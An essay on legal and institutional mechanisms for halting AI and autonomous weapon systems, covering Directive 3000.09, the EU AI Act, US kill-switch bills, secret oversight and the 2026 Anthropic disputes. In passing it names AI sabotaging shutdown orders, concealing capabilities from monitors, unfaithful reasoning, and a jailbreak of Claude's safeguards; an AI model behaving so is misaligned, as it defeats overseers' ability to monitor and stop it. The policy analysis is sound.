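The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, sets rules for weapons that select and attack targets with little or no human help. The department must test these weapons well enough to be confident that they will complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing".

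A drone might be ordered to search ten square kilometres for half an hour and attack any missile launcher it finds. If it has found nothing when the time runs out, it must either abandon the mission or request more time from its operator, and if it has lost contact, it must abandon the mission. This is close to a complete halting trigger, with a measurable condition, a required action and a machine to carry it out. But the threshold comes from the commander's intentions, so the rule will rarely take effect if the commander sets generous limits.

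The directive also requires clear procedures for trained operators to switch a weapon's functions on and off, but does not specify what evidence obliges an operator to use them. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines and any system that is not a weapon. On a plain reading, it therefore does not cover software that only recommends targets to people, even if those people approve hundreds of strikes a day.

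*Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, proposes treating the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours tighter definitions within the present framework, because people already confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". The definitions chosen will determine which operations must terminate or ask for operator input.

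The directive's wording may change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, requires the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the department would limit the risks if the update shortened testing or curtailed commanders' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). He credited the existing directive with ensuring that weapons "allow for termination", according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

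The government says annual reviews are needed because AI capabilities are changing rapidly, whereas the directive's first version stood for just over ten years. The 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, so some of the rules may be in a document that many overseers cannot read. A trigger that relies on the 2023 wording should quote it, because "Directive 3000.09" alone could mean something different after the next review.

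The Pentagon's AI principles, adopted in 2020, already call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. But a congressional watchdog found that the Pentagon's AI projects do not always follow its guidelines closely (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that a growing number of states and campaign groups want international regulation or a ban. Governments have negotiated mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, in a group of experts that decides by consensus, so any one state can block an agreement.

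In its 2023 report, the group agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. It also called for training operators. A limit on duration halts the operation without an order or a working radio. But the report is not binding, and those measures do not include naming someone who must call off an attack.

The group then began work on a "rolling text", a draft that its chair revises as the talks proceed. Versions from 2025 called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over these weapons. The group's mandate was to settle the elements of a possible instrument before the convention's review conference in November 2026. Any treaty would bind only the states that join it, and only after it enters into force.

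### European rules on AI and automated trading

The European Union's AI Act splits responsibility for halting a high-risk system between its supplier and the organisation that uses it. Under article 14, the supplier must build the system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it. Under article 26(5), the organisation must suspend use and inform the supplier and the regulator without undue delay if it has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

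Article 26(5) imposes a real duty to halt, since it names an actor, a condition and an action. Its threshold, "reason to consider", is low but vague. Perez points out that the Act does not settle who inside the organisation may order the suspension, what evidence they need or when use may resume.

Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but that year the EU's legislators agreed to postpone them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts and medical devices.

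The Act also excludes AI supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs it. The exclusion depends on how the AI is used, so if a navy lent its ship-tracking system to a police force, the Act could apply to the police's use of it.

Since 2018, European financial law has required any firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel immediately, as an emergency measure, any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue it uses. This is called "kill functionality" in the regulation. The firm must know which algorithm and which trader or client is behind each order, so that it can stop one without stopping the rest. Its compliance staff must have either direct access to the kill function or constant contact with someone who does, so that the power to stop trading does not rest only with the people who profit from it.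 Exchanges must also have a kill function, for instance to cancel a firm's orders when the firm cannot do so itself.

The rule leaves firms to decide when to cancel their unexecuted orders, and cancelling them does not undo completed trades. An American case shows the danger of leaving that decision until an incident happens. In August 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders into the market, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The SEC found that Knight had no written procedures to guide its staff in such an incident. The staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, and the faulty trading lasted about 45 minutes.

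### Seven binding provisions out of forty

Perez's survey suggests that these gaps are common. He examined forty instruments for governing AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None fully explains how the parties should coordinate a halt, what they must preserve or when operation may resume.

If a halt is not coordinated, part of the system may keep running. Without a duty to preserve evidence, a firm can delete the logs while stopping the system, and nobody can then establish whether the halt was justified. If no rule covers resumption, whoever controls the system can restart it as soon as others stop paying attention.

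South Korea's emergency shutdown for intelligent information services is binding but operates only at an agency's request. In the United States, Perez found no AI-specific instrument that gives anyone the power to halt a running system, which is why the government used an export-control order against Anthropic in June.

A short law can be a good one, because a legislature cannot foresee the safe state of every system and detailed rules would soon be out of date. But the law could require each operator to write down who may stop the system and what must happen before a restart, as it already requires chemical plants to write down their shutdown procedures.

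### Bills before Congress

American legislators proposed several remedies in 2026. The most direct is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the House on 23 July as H.R. 9917. It would cover companies that offer very large AI systems to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off particular users or shut the system down entirely.

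The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a halt after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred outside testing:

- Something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system's unintended conduct killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
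- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended.

The second condition could be met only after a disaster, but the other three might allow a halt before anyone is hurt. The June order against Anthropic would probably not have qualified, since a user's method of bypassing a model's safeguards is not on the list.

Under the *AI Kill Switch Act*, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order and would have to obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. The company would have to preserve the model and its operating data, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order, which the government would then verify. These requirements deal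 with evidence better than most of the instruments in Perez's survey, but the Act contains no conditions for restarting.

In the Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps. Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, supporters argue that no current law guarantees that the largest developers can shut down their systems, and one compares the bill to a braking system that would let American AI accelerate. A supplier could fairly reply that a mistaken order might keep its product offline for a week before anyone reviewed it. Armed forces have a further concern because the bill does not exempt models they use, so one department could order the shutdown of a system another was relying on in combat.

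A bipartisan Senate bill from Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand takes a milder approach to the commercial models the Pentagon buys. According to Vincent (2026) in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more would have to report serious security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours of discovering them. They would also have to report worrying behaviour within seven days of finding it material, and certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate. None of the duties she lists would require anyone to halt an operation. The reports could show the Pentagon that it needed to halt something, but 72 hours is far too slow for most operations.

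Congress's annual defence authorisation bill could turn some of Directive 3000.09 into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee completed its draft on 10 June. The draft would require autonomous weapons and military AI to have methods for intervention or termination, a fail-safe way to return to manual control, and records of how they selected targets. It would also bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

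Like the EU's article 14, the committee's text requires a means of stopping without stating when someone must use it. Its proposed repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses might help drafters more. The chance of a failure is often the least reliable number in a halting threshold, and records from many operations could replace some of the guesswork. The draft assigns checking these systems to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the department has proposed to cut by two-thirds. When the association described the text in July, it was still a committee draft, and both houses had yet to agree on a final version.

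### What the law requires in the strait

Few of these rules would apply to the task force. Additional Protocol I defines an "attack" as an act of violence against an adversary, and boarding and searching a ship is not normally one. Directive 3000.09 does not apply because the scoring system is not a weapon, and the AI Act does not apply because the system's use is military. If the Banks–Gillibrand bill passed and the supplier's contract were large enough, the supplier might have to tell the Pentagon that the scores were drifting, but nobody would have to stop the boardings.

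Other law, including limits on the use of force at sea, still protects the fishing crews, but it doesn't require a duty officer to halt after two mismatched hull numbers. That duty will exist only if the task force creates it, and an agreement with the review board may not bind an officer who comes on watch later. The board therefore asks the commander to issue the triggers as a standing order before the first boarding, so that an officer who ignores a trigger would be disobeying the commander.

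## Overseers who cannot be briefed, and who can stand in for them

The standing order binds the task force, but the three unbriefed members of the review board still may not read the reason for one of the order's triggers. They depend on their two briefed colleagues to tell them whether the secret sensor is still working. Legislators, judges and the public often depend in the same way on a stand-in, a cleared person or body that sees the secret facts and decides or reports on their behalf.

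### How few legislators the law lets in

American law defines a covert action as one meant to influence conditions abroad without revealing the government's role. *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* (50 U.S.C. § 3093) requires the president to approve each one in a written "finding" and normally to report it to the intelligence committees of both houses before it starts. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president may limit the report to eight members of Congress: the leaders of both parties in each house, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* traces this "Gang of Eight" to a 1980 law.

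The president must give the eight written reasons for the restriction, and within 180 days must either open the finding to the full committees or submit new reasons. The other committee members must still learn that the finding exists and receive a general description of it. The president can also delay telling anyone in Congress, but must then inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay.

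The eight have no veto. Agencies must keep the committees informed of "significant failures", but the section does not require a finding to state what would end the action. The definition excludes traditional military activities and activities meant mainly to gather intelligence, so it would probably not cover the patrol in the strait.

Military secrets have a separate rule, section 119 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, which bars the Pentagon from beginning a special access program until it has notified the defense committees and waited 30 days. The defense secretary may withhold information from the reports the section requires if including it would harm national security, but must then give it to the chair and senior minority member of each defense committee and subcommittee, twelve posts in all. A note to the section lists its annual reports as having ended in 2021, but the notice and the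 30-day wait remain. The U.S. Code also requires many other parts of the government to give congressional leaders 30 days' advance notice.

Those 30 days are the best opportunity for a committee to ask about halting. Without asking what the program does, its members could ask who may stop it and whether anyone outside the program will learn that it has been stopped.

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee consists of nine parliamentarians who oversee MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, it may examine a particular operation only if the prime minister asks it to, the agencies volunteer the information, or the committee and the prime minister agree that the operation is over and of significant national interest. The committee can therefore judge afterwards whether someone should have halted an operation, but it will hear about a live one only if the prime minister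 or the agencies choose to involve it. The government can also restrict its inquiries into past operations. In 2018 the committee ended an inquiry into the mistreatment of detainees between 2001 and 2010 because the government would not let it question the officers it wanted to hear from.

### The case for keeping them out

The government's best argument is that some operations would not happen if more people had to know about them. In January 1980 the CIA and Canada got six American diplomats out of Tehran on Canadian passports. The Carter administration did not tell Congress beforehand. A leak could have gotten the six killed and exposed the Canadians who had hidden them. A foreign partner may also reasonably refuse to help if dozens of legislators will hear of the operation.

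A committee that approves a live operation may also lose some independence, because it shares responsibility for the operation and may judge it gently if it goes wrong. Legislators are not commanders, and to call off a raid, a committee's members would need to be awake, informed and in agreement within minutes.

These are good reasons not to let legislators decide when to halt, but weaker reasons not to tell them whether anyone has that job. Restricting a briefing excludes people, and it also weakens oversight by the few who are admitted, because they often cannot consult their staff, a lawyer or an engineer. They hear one account, from the people who want to continue, and cannot test it.

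### The double black box

AI makes such an account harder to test, even for someone allowed to hear it. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that secret government decisions were already a "black box" to the public, and that AI puts a second one inside it, since people may be unable to explain how a system reached its result. She is concerned that the usual checks on secret decisions will fail together.

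*Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025) reviews Deeks's book and describes how oversight can fail. Government lawyers are supposed to judge whether an operation is legal, but they will struggle to trace the data behind an algorithm, especially if a contractor trained it. Legislators may not know which incidents to investigate, because they may not know why an AI-powered weapon failed, how much autonomy it had or whether an intelligence report relied on AI. They may also not want to know, because both parties believe that AI is key to competing with China. Deeks proposes a law that would restrict high-risk uses, require reports like those for covert action and create a joint congressional committee on AI.

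Patel, of the Brennan Center, accepts most of the diagnosis but doubts that the covert-action model fits. That model assumes separate, identifiable actions, whereas a battlefield system may run all day and produce thousands of results. Congress would have to decide which results it wanted to hear about. Patel is also more hopeful about disclosure. Congress has required the government to review important opinions of the secret surveillance court for release, and the public has learned a good deal from the redacted versions about programs that officials had long kept hidden.

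Another reply is that the inner box can be made less opaque. Higher Education Whisperer's *Welcome to the Next War* (2024), a blog post about a talk by Deeks, argues that engineers can build AI systems that explain their decisions when asked. Engineers can do this, but the explanations may be wrong. Chen and colleagues (2025) put hints into test questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25 per cent of the time. A better version of the reply is that investigators can rerun the same model on the same data and change one input at a time, which they cannot do with a human analyst. But they need the model, the data and the logs, and all three may be in the compartment.

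For decisions about halting, secrecy is a worse problem than not knowing how the system reaches its results. Even without knowing why a system gave a fishing boat a high score, a duty officer can see that the last ten searches found nothing. People who cannot see the search results can't judge the system this way.

### The warrantless surveillance program, 2001 to 2004

The United States once ran a secret program that would stop unless several people repeatedly signed off on it. On 4 October 2001, three weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept certain international communications without the court orders that a 1978 law ordinarily required. The agency also collected records of phone calls and internet messages in bulk, including those of Americans.

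Each authorisation lasted about 45 days. To renew it, intelligence officials wrote an assessment of the terrorist threat, a Justice Department lawyer reviewed the program's legality, the attorney general certified it, and the president signed. This was a default halt, in which an operation stops at a set time unless someone renews it. By March 2004 the program had come up for renewal roughly twenty times, and the president had renewed it every time.

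The White House decided who could be briefed on the program, and it approved very few people. Until 2003, John Yoo was the only lawyer in the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department's source of authoritative legal advice, who knew about the program. Attorney General John Ashcroft asked for his own deputy to be briefed, and the White House refused. The NSA's inspector general learned of the program only in August 2002. The inspectors general of five agencies published much of this history in a joint report in 2009, and the Justice Department's inspector general called the reliance on a single lawyer "extraordinary and inappropriate".

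A few congressional leaders received briefings but could do little with them. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not consult staff or lawyers and felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". He kept a sealed copy in the committee's secure rooms. The letter changed nothing at the time, but it later proved what he had objected to and when.

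The renewals stopped being routine after Yoo left. Patrick Philbin and Jack Goldsmith, who took over his work, found that his opinions did not accurately describe everything the NSA was doing and had serious legal flaws. They took their doubts to James Comey, who had become deputy attorney general in December 2003. Ashcroft then fell seriously ill, and Comey became acting attorney general with the next renewal due by 11 March 2004.

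Comey refused to certify the program. On the evening of 10 March, White House counsel Alberto Gonzales and chief of staff Andrew Card went to Ashcroft's hospital room to ask him to sign. Comey got there first. Ashcroft told Gonzales and Card that he shared the objections and that, in any case, Comey was now the attorney general. The next day the president renewed the program anyway, with Gonzales's signature in place of the attorney general's.

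Comey, FBI director Robert Mueller and several others prepared to resign. After speaking to Comey and Mueller on 12 March, the president agreed to changes. On 19 March he withdrew the authority to collect internet records in bulk and gave the NSA a week to stop. The rest of the program continued. In July the surveillance court approved a new legal basis for the internet collection, and it resumed.

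The halt came sixteen days after the refusal, covered one part of the program and lasted less than four months. The renewal deadline had not made anyone examine the program closely, because the same small group renewed it each time. The refusal came only after new lawyers read the old opinions critically. Even then it had no direct effect, since the White House could replace the missing signature with one of its own. The president relented because he risked losing his FBI director and much of the Justice Department's leadership at once. A drafter who relies on renewal should therefore specify whose approval is required and make sure that nobody can substitute a more willing signatory.

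The White House also had reasons for its position. Officials feared another attack, and on 10 March they consulted congressional leaders, who, according to Gonzales, wanted the program to continue. Some of those leaders later denied agreeing to that. The public learned of the program only in December 2005, when the *New York Times* reported it.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

In the surveillance case, officials kept secret an operation that perhaps should have stopped. In the dispute over Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the American government ordered a halt in June 2026 without disclosing its reasons. The sequence of events shows how hard it is to judge a halt from outside.

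Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and covered even the company's own foreign employees. By then the government had offered only verbal evidence, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Perez notes that the directive remains unpublished and its legal basis unstated.

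Anthropic complied the same day but objected. In the demonstration it had seen, the model found only a few minor software flaws. The company argued that if this were enough to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people, hardly any developer could release a new model.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, disclosed more of the evidence. The order had followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several vulnerabilities. In one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which Anthropic's first statement did not mention. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code.

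The filter that the company nevertheless trained, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Access then returned in stages:

1. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations.
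2. On 30 June it lifted the export controls on both models.
3. On 1 July Fable 5 became available again to users worldwide, while Anthropic and the government continued to discuss which further partners could have Mythos 5.

Anthropic's tests suggest that this was a false halt, because the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. But almost all the public information about the evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted the order lifted. The government may have known something it could not reveal, and publishing a working bypass while the model was online would have been reckless. The model was three days old and had many users, so officials could reasonably have acted on a small chance of serious harm. These reasons do not explain why officials could not show the full evidence to Anthropic, which already had the model, or to a cleared third party who could have told the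 public whether it was serious.

Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as a fragile truce. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to some future models and prompt notice of significant bypasses. It also began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a bypass on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use and how easily people can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score low on added capability. The company pointed out that governments have no agreed standard for when to act, and a scale like this could supply the missing threshold without anyone publishing the bypass.

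Other arrangements may be just as hard to see. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the administration was developing secret safety measures with AI companies, while lawmakers criticised its strategy as "ad-hoc".

### When a company holds the secrets

A company can keep information from overseers even when it isn't classified. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company withholds some safety information because it would help malicious actors and some because it is commercially sensitive. Anthropic instead gives evaluators deep access and has them publish their conclusions. METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating was the most ambitious test of that arrangement so far.

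According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic provided free use of its models. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests and remove any non-public information from the published version.

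The key evidence that Anthropic removed included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. Anthropic's customers knew less than this about the government's evidence in June.

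A comparison of two versions of the same document shows most clearly what a stand-in adds. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration at "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. The public statement was defensible, but it left out the doubt that mattered most for a threshold set at two. Readers know about that doubt only because METR had the private text.

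Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The company's reason was that the details could help its rivals accelerate, which is a safety concern as well as a commercial one if faster progress is dangerous. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the assessment at all, and urged Congress to subpoena the full version. A subpoena would let a few legislators stand in for the public, with a power to compel answers that METR lacks.

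METR's independence was also visibly strained. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of the METR team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. It disclosed all of this itself, and it has also disagreed in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey was too small and poorly framed to reveal much about the overall risk. Three months later Anthropic gave METR deeper access than before, but this is one favourable case, and a company under more pressure might react differently.

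### What stand-ins may see, order and say

METR could see a great deal, order nothing and reveal only part of what it learned. Older stand-ins have different combinations of these powers:

| Stand-in | What it sees | What it may order | What it may say afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical-trial monitoring committee | Results for each treatment group, which the trial's doctors do not see | Nothing, but sponsors usually follow its advice | "Continue" or "stop" during the trial, and its reasons later |
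| UK special advocate | The secret evidence in one court case | Nothing, but can argue before a judge who decides | Almost nothing to the person represented |
| US inspector general | Most of an agency's records | Nothing, but can recommend | Findings to the agency head and Congress, often with a redacted public version |
| UK judicial commissioner | A warrant application and the reasons for it | Can refuse the warrant | Mainly totals and serious errors, through an annual report |
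| METR at Anthropic | Internal data and staff that the company agrees to provide | Nothing | Its conclusions, and the fact that the company redacted evidence |

Clinical trials have a problem much like the strait's. Doctors who knew which treatment was working better might stop enrolling patients or treat them differently, so a separate committee reviews the results for them, often using stopping limits such as O'Brien and Fleming's. In 1989 such a committee stopped two drugs in an American trial of treatments for irregular heartbeats. Doctors had widely prescribed the drugs on the assumption that calmer heart rhythms meant fewer deaths. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, against 26 of 743 on a placebo. Because these committees meet on a schedule, their usual recommendation to continue reveals little about the results, and an unbriefed board could meet on a schedule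 for the same reason.

Special advocates are security-cleared British lawyers who represent someone in a case that relies on secret evidence. They can challenge the evidence and argue for more disclosure. But once they have read it, they generally cannot speak to that person about the case without the court's permission, so they may never learn that the person has an innocent explanation. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that people under restrictive "control orders" must receive a "gist", a summary of the allegations detailed enough for them to instruct their advocates effectively. Many special advocates have argued that the system remains unfair. A stand-in on a review board would have the same difficulty if an unbriefed engineer knew of a harmless reason for a strange sensor reading but the stand-in was not allowed to ask about it.

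Inspectors general investigate from inside an agency, usually after something has gone wrong. The defense secretary can block an inquiry by the Pentagon's inspector general on national-security grounds, but Congress must be notified. The president can also remove inspectors general. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about seventeen, and a federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors. A 2024 presidential memorandum gave much of the job of overseeing secret AI to privacy and civil-liberties offices, which Patel says have historically lacked the access and resources to do it.

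Of the five, only the judicial commissioners can stop anything by themselves. They are current or former senior judges who must approve surveillance warrants after a minister has signed them. A minister can ask the chief commissioner to reconsider a refusal, but cannot overrule one. In an urgent case, surveillance may begin before a commissioner has approved it, but must end if approval does not come within three working days. This lets operators act quickly without leaving the decision to them alone.

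The commissioners still depend on what the agencies tell them. In 2019 the chief commissioner found that MI5 had kept some intercepted data without the safeguards the law required. People inside MI5 had known of the problem for years before reporting it, and judges had meanwhile approved warrants based on incorrect assurances. A stand-in who can refuse approval but cannot inspect the operation can be misled as easily as a legislator.

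### How often they stop anything

Stand-ins rarely stop what they oversee. Between 1979 and 2012, the American surveillance court rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications, or about one in 3,000. British judicial commissioners also refuse very few applications. Clinical trials end early much more often, but usually for reasons other than an overseer's objection. Kasenda and colleagues (2014) followed 1,017 trials and found that about a quarter stopped early, most often because they could not recruit enough patients.

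A low refusal rate may be a sign of capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of the people it oversees. It may also mean that applicants prepare carefully because they expect scrutiny. When critics called the surveillance court a rubber stamp in 2013, its presiding judge had staff count changes to applications over three months. Judges had obtained substantive changes to 24.4 per cent of the applications, including some that the government withdrew.

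Even a good judge would refuse few applications if few were bad. Suppose 1 application in 500 is bad. A judge who caught 80 per cent of the bad ones would refuse 16 in 10,000, while a judge who approved everything would refuse none. Outsiders could tell the two apart only if they knew how many applications were bad, which is secret. A review board should therefore ask its stand-ins to report how often they demanded changes or more information, as well as how often they ordered a halt.

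The best evidence about capture comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories traditionally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit. In an experiment by Duflo and colleagues (2013), some factories instead received auditors at random. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The randomly assigned auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and their factories cut pollution.

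Measuring smoke is easier than assessing a secret sensor, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the remedy fits the other cases, where the overseen party selected its own overseer. The White House chose the one lawyer who reviewed its surveillance program, and Anthropic decides which evaluators to admit and what they may publish. Choosing at random is impractical when only a handful of people have the right clearance, but a legislature or court could choose the overseer, and a second cleared person could check a sample of the work.

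### The two briefed members

In the strait, the two briefed members stand in for their three colleagues, and the board writes down what those two may see, order and say.

They read the sensor technicians' logs, because a summary from the commander could mislead them just as MI5's assurances misled the judges. They may also consult a sensor engineer who does not report to the commander, so that neither ends up in Senator Rockefeller's position. The commander agrees to brief one such engineer from another command but refuses to admit anyone from the AI supplier, even though its cleared staff might otherwise have been the obvious choice.

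Either member can order a halt to the night boardings without giving a reason. The commander would rather require both to agree, since one nervous member could let a shipment through. The board points out that patrol boats will still follow high-scoring ships until daylight, so a false halt would do less damage than a second night of armed searches on fishing boats.

Every Friday the two members tell the other three whether they know of a reason to halt, whether anyone has refused them information and whether they disagree with each other. They use the same three sentences each week and change only "yes" or "no". The commander worries that even a "yes" could reveal that the sensor has a problem, so the answers stay within the board. If the two disagree, each puts a dated note in a safe that a cleared inspector can open later.

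The three unbriefed members still cannot judge whether their two briefed colleagues are right, but they can see when those two have stopped asking questions, because the board also receives a weekly count of the records the pair requested. The commander has no say in who replaces either briefed member.

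## When the AI supplier wants a say: Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2025 to 2026

The commander in the strait would not brief anyone from the company that supplied the AI. A supplier can still try to settle its limits beforehand, while the customer needs its signature. Anthropic tried this with the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025. They argued for about three months over particular uses and scenarios. When the talks failed in February 2026, the department banned Anthropic's products, and two federal courts later reached opposite results under different laws.

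### Two restrictions that only the customer could check

The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the background, which is mostly undisputed. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In July Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

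Anthropic required every customer to accept a usage policy, a list of prohibited uses. The department's version was looser than the public one. By January 2026 it permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, took charge of the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that he found "25 pages of terms and conditions", which barred even using Claude to plan missile or bomb strikes. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions.

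Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that the law had not caught up with AI surveillance. The government can buy data about Americans, and AI could combine it to show many people's attitudes and loyalties. Michael replied that AI companies themselves buy and scrape data on a huge scale, and that domestic surveillance was not the department's job.

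Each prohibition named a forbidden use but did not specify a measurement, a threshold or a person who had to stop, so neither was a halting trigger. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing the prohibitions. It could not see what the department asked Claude to do, so only the department could tell whether it was complying.

### Ninety seconds and a telephone call

Michael used imaginary attacks to show what the ban on autonomous weapons might rule out. In one, hundreds of drones descend at night on a base where everyone is asleep. People could not fight off so many, but an AI system could aim a laser at them. He said Anthropic granted an exception.

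In another scenario, hypersonic missiles are approaching, the military has 90 seconds to act, and no human can react fast enough. Michael says Anthropic answered that this might be an exception too, "but just call me every time something happens".

*Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reported both sides' versions of this exchange. People familiar with the administration said Amodei had told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during the attack. An Anthropic spokesman called that "patently false" and said every version of the company's proposed contract would have allowed missile defence. Michael maintains that 20 people in the room could confirm his account.

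The published versions also differ on the scenario, the date and what Anthropic demanded. A Washington Post report, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, describes a single intercontinental missile and places the meeting in January. In a court declaration, Michael dated the meeting to 4 December 2025 and described a somewhat narrower demand, that the department would have to call in real time to get an exception to one of Anthropic's red lines. The Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operational decisions beyond the usage restrictions. Both sides may be partly right, since Anthropic could have offered a written exception for missile defence and suggested a call for cases that nobody had written down.

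Whoever is right, phoning the company for permission would not work. The officer in the earlier missile-defence example had only five seconds to spare, and a company executive would know less than the officer. A written exception takes no time, because the officer already has permission.

Michael's broader complaint was that he could not know every exception "for a three-million-person department" or predict the future. A Pentagon official told Albergotti more bluntly, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." This is a strong objection to agreeing limits scenario by scenario. Negotiators might cover a drone swarm over a base but not one over a convoy, and an officer in the convoy would then have to guess whether the exception applied.

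Anthropic could not foresee every use either, so accepting all lawful uses would have meant approving some that nobody had imagined and for which nobody had tested Claude. Since neither side could list every use, they needed to agree on a default for the ones they had missed. An unlisted use goes ahead under the "all lawful uses" clause but not under Anthropic's prohibitions.

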